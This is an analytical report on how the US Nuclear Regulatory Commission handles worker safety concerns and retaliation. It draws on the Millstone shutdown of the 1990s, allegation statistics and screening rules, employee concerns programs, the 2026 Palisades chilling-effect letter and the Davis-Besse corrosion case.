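The Millstone Independent Review Group found similar failings in older cases. Some NRC staff had treated allegations as a burden that distracted them from more important work. In April 1989 an NRC review board had recorded that a claim of retaliation had no safety significance. NRC inspectors also wrongly reported no chilling effect at the plant in October 1990 and December 1995, while the company's own reviews from the same periods found one. The group thought employees were unlikely to answer truthfully when inspectors asked them directly whether they feared retaliation.

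The group mainly criticized the company. According to NRC (1996), management already knew about every problem the group identified, often from Northeast's own studies. Fear of retaliation was common among workers, and a 1996 company document reported that 38 percent of employees did not trust management enough to raise concerns willingly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) attributed the build-up of safety problems at Millstone to this fear, but fear is only part of the explanation, because Galatis, Blanch and many others did report problems, and managers left many of those problems unresolved.

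### The shutdown and the two orders of 1996

Unit 1 had shut down for refuelling in autumn 1995 and never ran again. TIME reported that DeBarba assigned 100 engineers to evaluate the plant, and that they found more than 5,000 items to deal with before it could restart. In January 1996 the NRC put all three reactors on its watch list of troubled plants. Units 2 and 3 also shut down that year. On 28 June the agency moved Millstone to its lowest category, which meant no reactor there could restart without a vote of the commissioners.

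The first of two orders followed on 14 August and required an outside contractor to check whether each reactor matched its approved design. At Unit 3 the company reviewed 88 safety-related systems, and the contractor, Sargent & Lundy, spent about 160,000 engineering hours on its own check, according to the NRC. That is almost 80 times the hours spent on a year's baseline inspection at a two-reactor site before the 2026 cut, so routine inspection could not have checked as much.

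The second order, issued on 24 October, dealt with the treatment of employees. Before any restart, Northeast had to produce a plan for resolving workers' concerns and preventing retaliation, and hire an independent firm to oversee the plan. The firm needed NRC approval and could have no previous direct involvement with Millstone. It would report to the NRC and the company at the same time, so that managers could not hold back its findings.

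### Measuring the recovery

Northeast hired Little Harbor Consultants as the overseer. The order required Little Harbor to audit how Northeast handled concerns and retaliation claims, monitor the company's corrections and survey employees. Oversight would end only when Northeast showed "by performance" that it had corrected the problems. Little Harbor, Northeast and the NRC's staff met about a dozen times to review progress.

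These measures were better than the NRC's earlier interviews, but they had no clear pass mark. In a later report, the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council called the state of the workplace "a subjective judgement" and said some employees were still uncomfortable reporting concerns to managers.

Unit 3 resumed power production in July 1998, after a shutdown of more than two years, and Northeast decided the same month to close Unit 1 permanently. The NRC cleared Unit 2 to restart in spring 1999. According to the NRC's *Report of Review* (1999), Little Harbor's president told the commissioners in January 1999 that the plant no longer needed full-time oversight, and three members of an employee group were also generally positive.

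The commissioners approved the end of the oversight order on 9 March 1999. On the same day, NRC (1999) announced a proposed $88,000 fine for retaliation against two contract employees in 1997, while the order was in force. The case shows that managers could still retaliate at one of the most closely watched plants in the country. This single case does not prove that the recovery had failed, since the retaliation happened early in the oversight and the NRC was looking much harder by then.

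### The fines and the guilty pleas

| Date | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 1993 | $100,000 | Retaliation against the engineer who reported the Rosemount transmitters |
| July 1994 | $220,000 | Delay in declaring a reactor cooling system unfit for use ($120,000), and retaliation against the employee who had assessed it ($100,000) |
| June 1996 | $100,000 (proposed) | Retaliation against a contractor's employee |
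| December 1997 | $2.1 million | Failure to keep the plant as designed and to correct known faults |
| March 1999 | $88,000 (proposed) | Retaliation against two contract employees |
| September 1999 | $10 million | Guilty pleas in federal court |

The fine of December 1997 was a record for the NRC at the time. The penalties for retaliation came to only $388,000, including the two proposed fines. The shutdown cost Northeast far more than any fine. In early 1996 the company expected it to cost $75 million through June alone, and repairs and lost revenue eventually brought the company close to bankruptcy. In a shareholder lawsuit, insurers of the company's officers and trustees agreed to pay Northeast $25 million, less legal fees, according to Burkhart in *Northeast Utilities Settles Nuclear Management*.

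Two Northeast subsidiaries pleaded guilty to 25 felonies involving false statements to nuclear regulators and environmental violations, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The pleas did not concern the fuel pool or retaliation. The false statements included certificates that control room operators had completed their training. The penalty was the largest in the commercial nuclear industry's history, according to the Associated Press' *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms*. It included $1 million for a professorship in business ethics at the University of Connecticut. Complaints by consumer groups and plant workers had prompted the federal investigation, Grist reported, so employees seem to have helped expose these offences too.

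### What the NRC decided

The NRC took almost four years to resolve the petition. In its *Issuance of Final Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (1999), dated 27 July, the NRC said it had partly granted all four requests. That was generous wording for the first two, because Northeast had chosen to close Unit 1 and the NRC had never suspended or revoked the licence.

The NRC ruled on the central charge that routine full-core offloads had not broken the licence. It decided that the words "abnormal" and "emergency" in the safety analysis did not limit how often the company could carry them out. But it found that the company had committed violations by starting offloads too early, running the cooling systems without procedures and twice giving the NRC incomplete information. The agency attributed these violations to "careless disregard" of its requirements, which was less serious than the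 deliberate lawbreaking Galatis had alleged. Most of the violations were too old for a fine, and the NRC chose not to impose one anyway because the company had already paid $2.1 million and replaced almost all of its nuclear management.

Galatis was therefore wrong about part of the law, but he was right that the plant had operated outside its safety analysis. The follow-up to his complaint also helped uncover much wider failures to keep the plant in line with its design, and the NRC required the company to correct them before Units 2 and 3 could restart.

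On retaliation, an independent team examined three sets of claims for the NRC in March 1999. It found enough evidence in two.

In the first, two engineering supervisors with strong appraisals had lost their posts in a 1993 reorganisation. One had supported the concern about the fuel pool and questioned whether a valve at Unit 1 would seal after 22 years without maintenance. Managers resisted his conclusion, partly on legal grounds, until a 1995 test showed that the valve was unreliable and the staff voted 17 to 1 that he had been right. The other had challenged the company over pumps, valves and heat exchangers.

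The team also upheld the claim of an electrical engineering supervisor. He had reported being threatened with firing if safety work prolonged an outage, and the company dismissed him about nine months later.

Three of the 102 people whom Northeast laid off in January 1996 made the claim that failed. Two had been involved with a well-known Millstone whistleblower. Their colleagues confirmed that their work had been weak. But the score sheets of the employees who kept their jobs no longer existed, so the team could not check whether the company had judged everyone by the same standard.

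The team recommended no penalty in the two proven cases because the 1996 order seemed to have corrected the problem. The NRC nevertheless issued a notice of violation in April 1999, more than five years after the supervisors were demoted, but the decision could not restore their posts. The agency also reprimanded a manager, H. P. Risley, over one of the 1993 demotions. He denied contributing to any violation, according to the NRC's *Letter of Reprimand Dated April 6, 1999* (2000).

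Galatis made none of these claims himself. In March 1996 he still worked for Northeast, but he believed his nuclear career was over and was thinking of entering divinity school. He told TIME that he would not blow the whistle if he had the choice again.

### Why the concern succeeded

The NRC had begun to act on Millstone before *Time* put the story on its cover in March 1996. *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (Taylor, 1996) listed the agency's response on 23 January. By then the NRC had held a public meeting and demanded a sworn statement of how Northeast would obey its licence, and the Inspector General had reported. The watch-list decision followed six days later. The cover may have added to the pressure for the June decision and the two orders, and reporters' questions before publication may have had some effect.

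The petition fits the dates better. In the three years before it, Galatis obtained two task forces, several favourable opinions and a minor violation notice. In the five months after it, the NRC opened most of the inquiries that led to the orders. But the petition does not fully explain the orders either. NRC investigators had opened a case on the offloads in May 1994, and Northeast had asked for its licence change three weeks before Galatis filed. That request gave him leverage because the company needed the NRC's approval before its autumn refuelling.

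The lawyer and the advocacy group filed the petition together, so their effects cannot be separated from those of the petition. They probably helped to make it public. *The Christian Science Monitor* covered it that same month, and Connecticut politicians were soon asking questions. Galatis had previously sent much the same information to the NRC without this attention, with little result.

The effect of Section 211 is the hardest to assess. Galatis kept his job for almost four years after his first memo. Fear of a retaliation case may have restrained his managers, but the publicity would also have made dismissing him awkward. He does not seem to have relied much on legal protection, and Blanch said that he "knew the NRC wouldn't protect him."

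The law probably helped him more through the complaints other workers had filed under it earlier. When the NRC put Millstone on the watch list, its reasons included repeated findings by the agency and the Department of Labor that managers had retaliated against workers. Some of those findings existed only because employees had filed complaints, and those employees often suffered greatly for it.

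## What the NRC's allegation records show

From 1990 to 1992 the NRC received 1,997 allegations about power reactors. Millstone accounted for 251 of them, more than any other plant, according to an NRC review (1994). The agency has recorded allegations in a single national database since late 1982, including those about plants that never made the news. The records therefore give a broader picture than case histories of how often workers take concerns to the regulator and how often it confirms them.

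### How the NRC handles a concern

Suppose a technician phones the NRC's hotline to report that a colleague is logging pump tests that nobody ran. The NRC accepts any concern that fits its definition of an allegation, however minor, according to the NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016). The allegation coordinator for the technician's region receives the report and prepares the case for a review board of managers and technical staff, which should meet within 30 days. An NRC lawyer and an investigator would also attend, because faking a test record may be a deliberate violation.

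The coordinator then writes to the technician, describing the concern as the NRC understands it, so that the technician can correct any mistake early. If the case is still open after 180 days, the technician should receive a progress letter. A closure letter eventually gives the NRC's findings on each concern and the reasons for them. Investigators sometimes drop a less important case for lack of staff, and the coordinator has to tell the worker that the NRC reached no conclusion.

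Most cases keep to the timetable. In 2002, only two of 751 review boards met late, according to the NRC's *Status of Allegation Program*. The longer delay began when someone wrote to an inspector who was away on another assignment. NRC staff mistook the letter for routine paperwork because of its envelope, and the board met 101 days late. The NRC discovered the mistake when the writer asked the plant's resident inspectors whether they knew about the letter.

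The NRC keeps workers' names out of its tracking database, and inspectors try to hide that a complaint prompted their questions. This is difficult when only a few people know about the fault. In 1996, the agency admitted that its staff had accidentally revealed several workers' identities over the previous year (Poslusny, 1996, *Annual Report of the Allegation Advisor*). It confirmed no such disclosures in 2002.

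Before the board refers a concern to the company, it considers whether managers could work out who complained, whether the worker objects or has already raised the concern with the company without success, and how well the company has handled earlier concerns. The technician's report would be a poor candidate for referral if only two people worked on the pump. In the early 1990s, the NRC's regional offices referred between 7 and 15 percent of allegations to companies.

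### The 1994 review

In July 1993, the NRC asked five senior officials to review how it treated whistleblowers, as its Inspector General was criticising how it protected them. The team wrote to about 300 people, including workers who had reported concerns or filed retaliation complaints and lawyers who had represented them. It also held public meetings near plants in Texas, Arizona, Connecticut and Tennessee. Its report, NUREG-1499, appeared in January 1994 with 47 recommendations.

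Almost all the workers who commented from experience opposed referral. Some called it "the wolf guarding the sheep", and several said it almost automatically exposed the person who had complained. A few would have preferred the NRC to name them, because they thought a company would be less likely to harass a known whistleblower. Companies wanted the NRC to refer every technical concern to them, because they were responsible for safety and could start repairs at once.

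The team considered ending referrals but decided to keep them. If inspectors had to follow up every concern themselves, the NRC would need more staff, and some important repairs might have to wait.

Workers also complained that the NRC was slow and rarely told them what was happening. Some said inspectors had closed their cases without understanding the fault, because nobody had called them to check. Others felt inspectors had examined their credibility instead of the problem. These comments came from people who chose to respond, so they are better evidence of the kinds of problems that could arise than of how common they were.

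The NRC adopted all but four of the recommendations. It appointed a senior official to oversee the programme, set deadlines, began regular audits and opened a free telephone line. One of the rejected proposals would have asked companies to keep paying workers who alleged retaliation until the Department of Labor made a first ruling. Another was to survey workers on whether they felt free to raise concerns, and the other two dealt with the size of fines.

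In *Response to the Report of the Review Team*, Taylor (1994) also opposed publishing raw counts of allegations for each plant, arguing that an analysis of trends would be more useful. The NRC later began publishing these counts, so outsiders can now check its analysis against them.

The NRC's delays in closing allegations shrank. In late 1995 the agency took an average of 248 days to close a technical allegation and 472 days to close one involving wrongdoing. Two years later the averages were 145 and 354 days (Travers, 1999, *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Allegation Program from Review of Survey Forms*). In fiscal year 2002 the agency closed 96 percent of technical allegations within 180 days.

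The NRC also surveyed random samples of people who had made allegations. In 1995, 45 of 145 replied, and 19 of them were critical, most often of delays. In 1997, 44 of 150 replied, and 17 were critical, most often because they thought the NRC had reached the wrong conclusion or had not investigated well. Only about 30 percent replied to each survey, so the results are weak evidence of how satisfied people were overall.

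The replies were more useful for finding mistakes. The NRC matched 16 of the critical replies from 1997 to particular cases and found that four needed more work, though one needed only an explanation for a late response. The feedback forms that the NRC began enclosing with closure letters in 1999 might have helped it find more such cases. But the commissioners ended the practice in October 2002 because few people replied and the replies led to few changes.

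The NRC did not answer the objection to referring allegations to companies. Its technical staff spent about 64,000 hours on allegations in fiscal year 1998 and about 32,500 in 2002. The agency attributed the decline partly to fewer reactor allegations and partly to referring more allegations to companies. Referral became an issue again after allegations in 2007 that security guards at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were inattentive. The NRC then conducted several internal reviews and issued new guidance on when to ask a company for information and how to judge its reply.

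### The number of allegations since 1990

The NRC has changed what it counts, so the published figures do not form a single series. The table's second and third rows are totals of the NRC's site-by-site figures. They cover only "onsite" allegations, which come from anonymous sources or from current or former employees of the licensee or its contractors.

| Period | What the count covers | Total | Average per year |
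|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1992 | Power reactors, all sources | 1,997 | 666 |
| 1998–2002 | Operating reactors, onsite sources | 1,688 | 338 |
| 2020–2024 | Operating reactors, onsite sources | 714 | 143 |
| 2023 | Reactors, materials licensees and vendors, all sources | 268 | 268 |
| 2024 | Reactors, materials licensees and vendors, all sources | 261 | 261 |

Onsite allegations fell by 58 percent between the two five-year periods. Plant closures explain only a small part of this, because the average per site also fell by about half, from roughly five a year to two and a half. The drop would have been larger without the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which accounted for 99 of the 714 allegations, nearly all during construction and startup.

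Allegations rose in 1996 and 1997, then fell by 23 percent in fiscal year 1998. They began falling again in 2015 and rising again in 2021, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. The totals for 2023 and 2024 were the highest since about 2018 but far below those of the early 1990s, even though the recent figures also include allegations about materials licensees (such as fuel factories and hospitals) and vendors.

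### How many concerns the NRC confirms

In the late 1990s the NRC judged about 65 percent of allegations to be unsubstantiated. From 2020 to 2024 it substantiated an average of about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and 47 percent of concerns about materials licensees. Both rates peaked in 2023, at 26 and 56 percent. In 2024 they fell to 18 and 39 percent, though some of the materials concerns were still open when the NRC calculated the rate.

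The latest rates may change as the NRC finishes more cases. In June 2026 it still had roughly 80 open allegations about operating reactors, according to its *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received*.

The lower rate for reactors may reflect the kinds of concerns raised rather than less reliable workers. Many reactor concerns are about retaliation, and by the end of April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation claims it received in 2024, although many were still open. Many materials concerns come from members of the public who have seen radioactive products, such as gunsights, for sale online. Those concerns are probably easier to check than retaliation claims, which require officials to judge a manager's motives.

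An allegation may be recorded as "unsubstantiated" even if it is true. An anonymous worker may give too little detail for anyone to investigate, or the evidence may be gone by the time an inspector arrives. A substantiated concern may be only partly true and may involve no violation. The substantiation rate is therefore a rough measure of how often the NRC could confirm something, not of how often workers were right.

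### The screening rule

The NRC uses onsite allegations to decide which workplaces to examine more closely. It compares the number of allegations at each reactor site with the median for all sites, which was three in 2024. Larger workforces usually produce more allegations, so the threshold for closer examination is higher at larger sites.

| Type of site | Threshold | Threshold in 2024 | Fewest allegations that would trigger a review |
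|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor, or fewer than 800 people | 2.25 times the median | 6.75 | 7 |
| Two reactors, or 800 to 1,000 people | 3 times the median | 9 | 10 |
| Three reactors, or more than 1,000 people | 4.5 times the median | 13.5 | 14 |

Two sites, each with two reactors, exceeded their thresholds. Saint Lucie in Florida had 20 allegations, up from four in 2023, and Quad Cities in Illinois had 11, up from three. The Harris plant in North Carolina, which has one reactor, had six allegations and fell one allegation short.

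The result depends heavily on how the NRC sets the rule. The 2002 version also included any site with more than twice the median number of allegations if that site's number had risen by at least half in a year. That version would have added Sequoyah in Tennessee, where allegations doubled from four to eight.

The median of three also seems to exclude nine sites with no onsite allegations in 2024. If the NRC had included them, the median would have been two. Given their number of reactors, Sequoyah, Harris, Davis-Besse in Ohio and Columbia in Washington State would then also have qualified for review.

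### What inspectors found at Saint Lucie and Quad Cities

At Saint Lucie, the allegations included ten concerns about a chilling effect, six about retaliation and five about the plant's system for correcting faults. Most of the chilling-effect concerns came from the operations department, which runs the reactors.

NRC inspectors first interviewed 12 people in engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. These employees felt free to raise concerns, although most were reluctant to use the employee concerns program. A safety culture specialist then led interviews with about 75 people in operations, where senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled work environment. Most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their own chain of command.

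The finding was serious because operators are among the first to see when a reactor is behaving oddly. If the NRC had relied only on the first 12 interviews, it would have missed the problem. The allegations helped it identify the right department.

The NRC substantiated the chilled environment but none of the six retaliation concerns. A third of the people who raised those concerns chose not to pursue them. The NRC issued no chilling effect letters in 2024 to Saint Lucie or anyone else. It uses these letters to tell a company that its work environment is chilled and to ask for a plan to correct it. In March 2025 inspectors interviewed another 29 people, mostly from operations, and found no new problems with the safety culture.

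From 1998 to 2002, the Saint Lucie plant had 108 onsite allegations, more than any other operating site. The NRC later described it as a site with a historically average number of allegations. That was true of the few years before the description, but a five-year comparison could not show the earlier high count.

At Quad Cities, by contrast, inspectors judged the safety-conscious work environment adequate, meaning that employees felt free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. In late 2024 the inspectors spoke to 179 people from five departments, including security, in interviews and focus groups. Concerns about security were the most common, but there was no strong pattern. Only one allegation described a chilled environment, and it was anonymous and too vague to investigate.

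The NRC examined two plants because of their high counts. It found a serious problem in a key department at one and judged the climate at the other adequate. That is a reasonable result for a screening rule, since a false alarm mainly takes up a few weeks of inspectors' time. However, two sites are too few to establish how often the rule is right, and the NRC did not do similar reviews at a random selection of plants with lower counts.

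Allegations at Saint Lucie and Quad Cities later fell. The NRC's tables now list 21 at Saint Lucie for 2024, three for 2025 and two for the first nine months of 2026. Quad Cities had three in each of the last two periods. Palisades had 12 by September 2026, the most of any operating reactor site that year.

### Why a low count can mislead

Davis-Besse is the clearest example of why a low number of allegations shouldn't be treated as a good sign. The NRC received no onsite allegations about the plant in 2000 and two in 2001, so a screening rule based on those numbers would have missed it while corrosion was damaging the lid of the reactor vessel. The company discovered the severe corrosion in March 2002, and the NRC received 27 allegations that year. The company's own analysis found weaknesses in its safety culture and a lack of confidence in its employee concerns program.

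Quad Cities also had a problem with its environment for raising concerns before its allegation count rose. The NRC followed up on the problem with a special inspection in August 2023. The plant had only three onsite allegations that year.

Counts also rise for reasons largely unrelated to a plant's hidden faults. About three-quarters of the 28 allegations at Indian Point in 2002 concerned security, after the September 2001 attacks. Most of the ten at North Anna in Virginia that year concerned the replacement of the reactor vessel's lid. In 1996, people contacting the NRC about other plants mentioned job cuts and *Time*'s article on Millstone. One person can also distort a small count. A single member of the public made all eight allegations in 1996 about Shieldalloy, a metals company.

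As at Palisades, a rise in allegations alone doesn't show whether there are more problems or whether workers' trust in the NRC or their managers has changed. The 1994 review similarly pointed out that a badly run plant might have few allegations because its workers don't care about safety, don't notice the problems, or are too afraid to report them.

Companies' own counts of the concerns workers report to managers would help separate these explanations. If a plant's allegations to the NRC fell from ten to two while reports to managers rose from 200 to 300, workers would probably have come to trust their managers more. If both numbers fell, fear would be a more likely explanation. The NRC does not publish the companies' counts alongside its own.

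Without them, the NRC's explanation for the decline after 1997 is hard to judge. The agency believed that companies had become better at handling concerns, so more employees were using internal channels. That may be right, and it would be an important success for the policy. But the decline could also have occurred because workers had grown more afraid of speaking to the NRC.

At Saint Lucie, the NRC could compare its records with the company's. Both showed an increase in concerns from the operations department in 2024. The NRC also recorded a sharp rise in retaliation concerns, while the company recorded none. Workers who believe their managers have punished them may avoid the company's own program, so internal totals also need careful reading.

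For the 1994 review, the research organisation Battelle proposed surveying workers at two plants with many allegations of harassment, two with a moderate number and two with few. If workers were most fearful at the plants with many allegations, the counts would be a useful warning sign. Battelle put the cost at $125,000 to $150,000. The NRC deferred the idea of a survey and later rejected it.

### How serious the confirmed concerns were

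The 1994 review named several workers' reports that clearly mattered. The NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after concerns about whether its control room operators were paying attention. A worker at Radiation Technology, a New Jersey company, reported that safety interlocks on a large irradiator had been bypassed. These devices prevent people from being exposed to the radiation source, and the NRC stopped the operation. Workers were also the first to tell the NRC about three problems that affected many plants, involving a fire barrier called Thermo-Lag, the Rosemount transmitters that Paul Blanch had reported, and water-level instruments at boiling water reactors.

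The NRC chose these examples to show why reporting concerns is valuable, so they are weak evidence about the typical concern. By contrast, few of the hundreds of concerns that the two Millstone workers submitted led to even a minor violation. The annual reports break concerns down by subject but do not rank them by danger, so they do not show how serious a typical concern is.

One of the six tables listed in the NRC's *Statistics on Allegations* counts substantiated allegations that led to a "regulatory response", leaving out those in which the NRC confirmed a fact but did not act. This is the closest thing to a measure of importance, but it does not distinguish a missing signature from a cooling system that would have failed in an accident. The NRC already grades violations by severity, so it could publish the grade of any violation that a worker's report helped to uncover.

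## Internal reporting channels, worker surveys and inspections of workplace climate

Workers raise far more concerns with their own companies than with the NRC. In 1996 the NRC estimated, without explaining how, that workers raised hundreds of concerns a day inside their companies. Even 200 a day would be 73,000 a year, more than a hundred times the number of allegations a year that the NRC had been receiving about power reactors in the early 1990s. Most of these concerns would have been routine, but the hidden faults that do come to light probably do so mainly inside the company.

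### How an employee concerns program works

Suppose a buyer at a nuclear plant notices that a supplier's test certificate for a batch of valves looks like a copy of an older one. The buyer's manager wants the valves on site by Friday. The buyer would ordinarily report this through the corrective action program, the plant's system for recording faults and tracking their repair. The buyer files a short report, managers grade its importance, and someone is assigned to check the certificate. Many people at the plant can read the report, usually including the buyer's manager.

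If the buyer is afraid of the manager, the buyer can go to the employee concerns program instead. Typically, a small staff runs the program and reports to a senior executive, not to the managers of engineering, maintenance or purchasing. An investigator interviews the buyer in private, examines the certificate and reports back. If the valves are suspect, the investigator can enter the fault in the corrective action program without naming the buyer.

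| | Corrective action program | Employee concerns program |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Fixing faults | Hearing concerns that workers will not take to their managers |
| Who handles the report | The managers and engineers responsible for the work | Dedicated staff outside the chain of command |
| Worker's identity | Usually visible to colleagues | Confidential, and often anonymous if the worker wishes |
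| Complaints about a manager's behaviour | Poorly suited | A normal part of the work |
| Required at a power reactor | Yes, under the quality assurance rules | No |

As with reports to the NRC, the manager may still guess who complained if only a few people handle valves. A worker who writes an anonymous note avoids an interview, but then the investigator cannot ask which certificate the worker meant.

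### What the NRC expects and what it requires

No general NRC rule requires an employee concerns program. In its 1996 policy, the NRC encouraged companies to offer a credible alternative to the chain of command, such as an ombudsman or a concerns program, but left the choice to them, suggesting that they consider their size, the hazards of their work and their history of allegations. Even the wider goal of a workplace where people feel free to speak is "expected, although not required by regulation", according to the NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005).

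The NRC has sometimes used stronger language with individual licensees. In a letter to MURR, a research reactor at the University of Missouri, it wrote that licensees "must promote" such an environment and asked what the operator was doing to promote it. The NRC can also make the expectation binding on one licensee by issuing an order, as it did at Millstone in 1996.

After the 1996 policy, the NRC considered going further in a paper that set out a standard approach for all licensees, with defined attributes of a good workplace, warning signs to monitor and remedies the agency could impose. The paper's draft wording could have become a regulation. In August 1999 the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned for a narrower rule on training managers in their duties towards employees who raise concerns. The NRC rejected the petition in April 2004 and chose to publish advice instead.

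Industry resistance helps to explain this caution. Some commenters on the draft 1996 policy called its description of concerns programs too prescriptive. They also saw its expectations about overseeing contractors as new requirements imposed without the necessary legal steps. The NRC then stressed that concerns programs were optional. It published the later advice for comment as *Proposed Generic Communication; Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2004) and heard from 15 licensees, one organisation and two individuals.

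A reasonable argument against a rule is that the NRC cannot easily make employees trust an office it requires a company to open. The NRC believed a program's success depended mainly on visible support from managers and on how employees perceived the program. It warned in 2005 that its recommended practices might achieve nothing without further effort by a site's management.

Those practices include letting employees report concerns during working hours, setting penalties for retaliation by colleagues as well as supervisors, and teaching managers how to listen. The NRC promised that its inspectors would not use the advice as a new standard for judging plants. In December 2025 the NRC was still referring companies to it.

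### Arguments for and against internal channels

An internal report can reach someone who knows the equipment and can stop work the same day. The NRC's inspectors may need to obtain drawings and learn how the system works before judging a concern. Even after the improvements of the 1990s, the agency took months to close a typical technical allegation. The NRC would also need a much larger staff to investigate every concern that companies now resolve themselves.

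The main weakness of internal channels is that they depend on management. Workers who distrust the plant's leaders need an alternative channel most, but those leaders pay for it and appoint its staff. At Saint Lucie, even workers who felt free to raise concerns were mostly reluctant to use the internal program.

Going around a supervisor can also cause resentment. The NRC acknowledged in 1996 that first-line supervisors might see employees who bypassed them as "problem employees" and recommended training to reduce the conflict. It also removed a passage from its draft policy after critics warned that it might deter frightened workers from contacting the agency. The final version still expects workers to raise concerns with their employer before they contact the NRC, or at the same time.

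Confidentiality can even weaken a worker's legal position, because a retaliation claim fails if the employer did not know or suspect who made the report. If a confidential reporting program keeps a worker's name secret and a manager later dismisses that worker, the manager can plausibly deny having known who made the report. A signed report in the corrective action program would provide dated proof of who made it, but the manager would also learn whom to blame.

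The program's files belong to the company, so its lawyers may use them to prepare a defence. Lawyers can also direct an investigation from the start and then argue that its findings are legally privileged and can be withheld from the worker. The files can also help the worker, for example if they record a complaint made a month before a dismissal. Neither companies nor the NRC publishes figures showing whether the files more often help the company or the worker.

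### How the NRC inspects a workplace climate

NRC inspectors cannot measure fear directly, so they compare several kinds of evidence. They interview workers alone and in focus groups, read files from the corrective action and employee concerns programs, and watch how people behave in meetings. A focus group can show that many people share a worry, but a frightened worker may say little in front of colleagues. Private interviews avoid that problem but take longer.

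Inspectors can check what workers say against documents. If workers say that they report everything, but a department of 30 people has filed two reports in a year, the inspectors have reason to ask more questions. Many reports and few repairs suggest that workers speak up but managers do not respond.

If the NRC concludes that a work environment is chilled, it can send the company a chilling effect letter. Its allegation manual contains the instructions for these letters. The letter is a request, not an order, and carries no fine. It puts pressure on the company through publicity and the possibility of stronger NRC action later.

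### The Palisades letter of October 2026

The NRC sent a chilling effect letter to Holtec, the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan, on 13 October 2026 and announced it publicly (NRC, 2026). Palisades is set to become the first American reactor to return to service after a shutdown that was meant to be permanent. Its previous owner, Entergy, shut it in May 2022. Holtec took it over to dismantle it but soon decided to restart it.

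The NRC opened its inspection on 20 July because routine inspections and "other avenues" had pointed to possible workplace problems. It did not name those avenues, but they may have included the growing number of allegations about the plant. The team consisted of the agency's safety culture program manager, a reactor inspector and a senior resident inspector. They reviewed records, observed work and interviewed staff until 3 September.

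They found no violations or other significant safety issues, and most staff felt free to raise concerns. But employees in the two chilled departments, supply chain and quality assurance, were hesitant to use every available channel.

These two departments matter a great deal during a restart, when an old plant needs replacement parts and someone has to notice if a supplier's paperwork looks wrong. When a fuel assembly tilted in the reactor in September, the fault was obvious and Holtec stopped loading fuel. A doubtful certificate for a valve could easily be missed unless someone in one of the departments spoke up. The NRC's findings do not connect either department with the tilted assembly.

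Holtec's managers had already had warnings about the two departments. The NRC found signs of trouble in information from the corrective action program, the employee concerns program and other sources, and judged that any steps the managers had taken had not worked. An employee concerns program can warn executives of a problem and still fail if they do not solve it.

The NRC asked Holtec to tell its workforce about the letter and to commission an evaluation from an independent organisation with experience of nuclear workplaces. The evaluators were to interview or survey enough people, from enough parts of the site, to support meaningful conclusions. Before they began, Holtec was to send the NRC a plan covering:

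- immediate steps to ensure acceptable performance during the evaluation;
- the evaluators' independence from the departments concerned;
- the possibility of similar problems elsewhere in the organisation;
- corrective actions and ways of measuring whether they worked; and
- the effectiveness of the corrective action and employee concerns programs.

The plan was due within 30 days, by 12 November, and the NRC wanted to meet Holtec about two weeks after receiving it. The agency said it would make Holtec's response public.

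Unlike the order at Millstone, the letter did not require the workplace to improve before the restart. The NRC was confident that the "isolated" problems would not adversely affect the restart, because the plant also had supervision, cooperation between departments and independent checks of work. The supervision and the checks are less reassuring than they sound, because a supervisor cannot correct a fault that employees are reluctant to mention, and quality assurance is itself part of the independent checks.

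World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported on 30 November that the restart was continuing, with all 204 fuel assemblies in the reactor and its lid bolted on. Testing would come next, then a gradual rise in temperature and pressure. Fadi Diya, the Holtec executive to whom the NRC had addressed its letter, said the company's focus remained "firmly on safety". The article did not mention the letter or the evaluation.

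### What a survey can add

GAO wanted the NRC itself to find out how workers felt, but the NRC instead recommends that companies use surveys, performance indicators and observations of behavior. Companies do not have to publish the results.

A high average can hide a problem like the one at Palisades. Suppose a plant has 600 workers, 40 of them in two departments where many are afraid to speak up. If 95 percent of the other 560 feel free to speak, but only half of the 40 do, the plant-wide result is still 92 percent. A random sample of 60 workers would include only about four from the two departments. The company would need to survey everyone in those departments and report their answers separately, in groups large enough that managers couldn't identify individuals.

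The wording of survey questions also matters. People are inclined to answer yes to "Would you report a safety problem?", especially quality assurance inspectors, whose job is to report problems. "In the past year, did you decide not to report a concern?" is about actual behaviour. A worker who has seen a colleague suffer for speaking up may also find it easier to say so than to admit being afraid. Even a well-worded survey covers only concerns that workers recognised, so it cannot reveal a fault that everyone has come to regard as normal.

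### Davis-Besse and the reports nobody connected

Workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had seen signs of trouble for years before March 2002, when the company found a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid in this type of reactor, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling systems.

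The federal law had existed for more than 20 years, and the plant had both a corrective action program and an employee concerns program. Staff had used the corrective action program to record boric acid on the lid, and had repeatedly cleaned acid deposits from the air coolers in the reactor building. From 1999, rust-coloured particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors, so workers changed them much more often than usual. Photographs from the refuelling outage in spring 2000 showed rust-red deposits running from openings around the lid.

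Managers largely treated these problems as separate nuisances. Staff cleaned the coolers, replaced the filters and removed some of the deposits from the lid, but they did not find out where all the acid was coming from. For about a decade the company had also put off cutting larger openings that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean. Closing each report made the plant's records look orderly while the corrosion continued.

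The NRC missed the pattern too, although its inspectors knew about several of the symptoms. In August 2001 the agency asked the owners of similar reactors about cracked nozzles. It wanted the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002.

Fear of retaliation is therefore at best a partial explanation. Employees had reported much of the evidence, and Section 211 protects people who make reports but does not require anyone to act on those reports. The NRC's *Safety Culture Trait Talk* (2014) describes a good environment for raising concerns as one that also has well-developed systems for ranking problems and finding their causes. Davis-Besse lacked such systems in practice, so even a worker with no fear of retaliation might have reported a dirty filter and not pursued it further.

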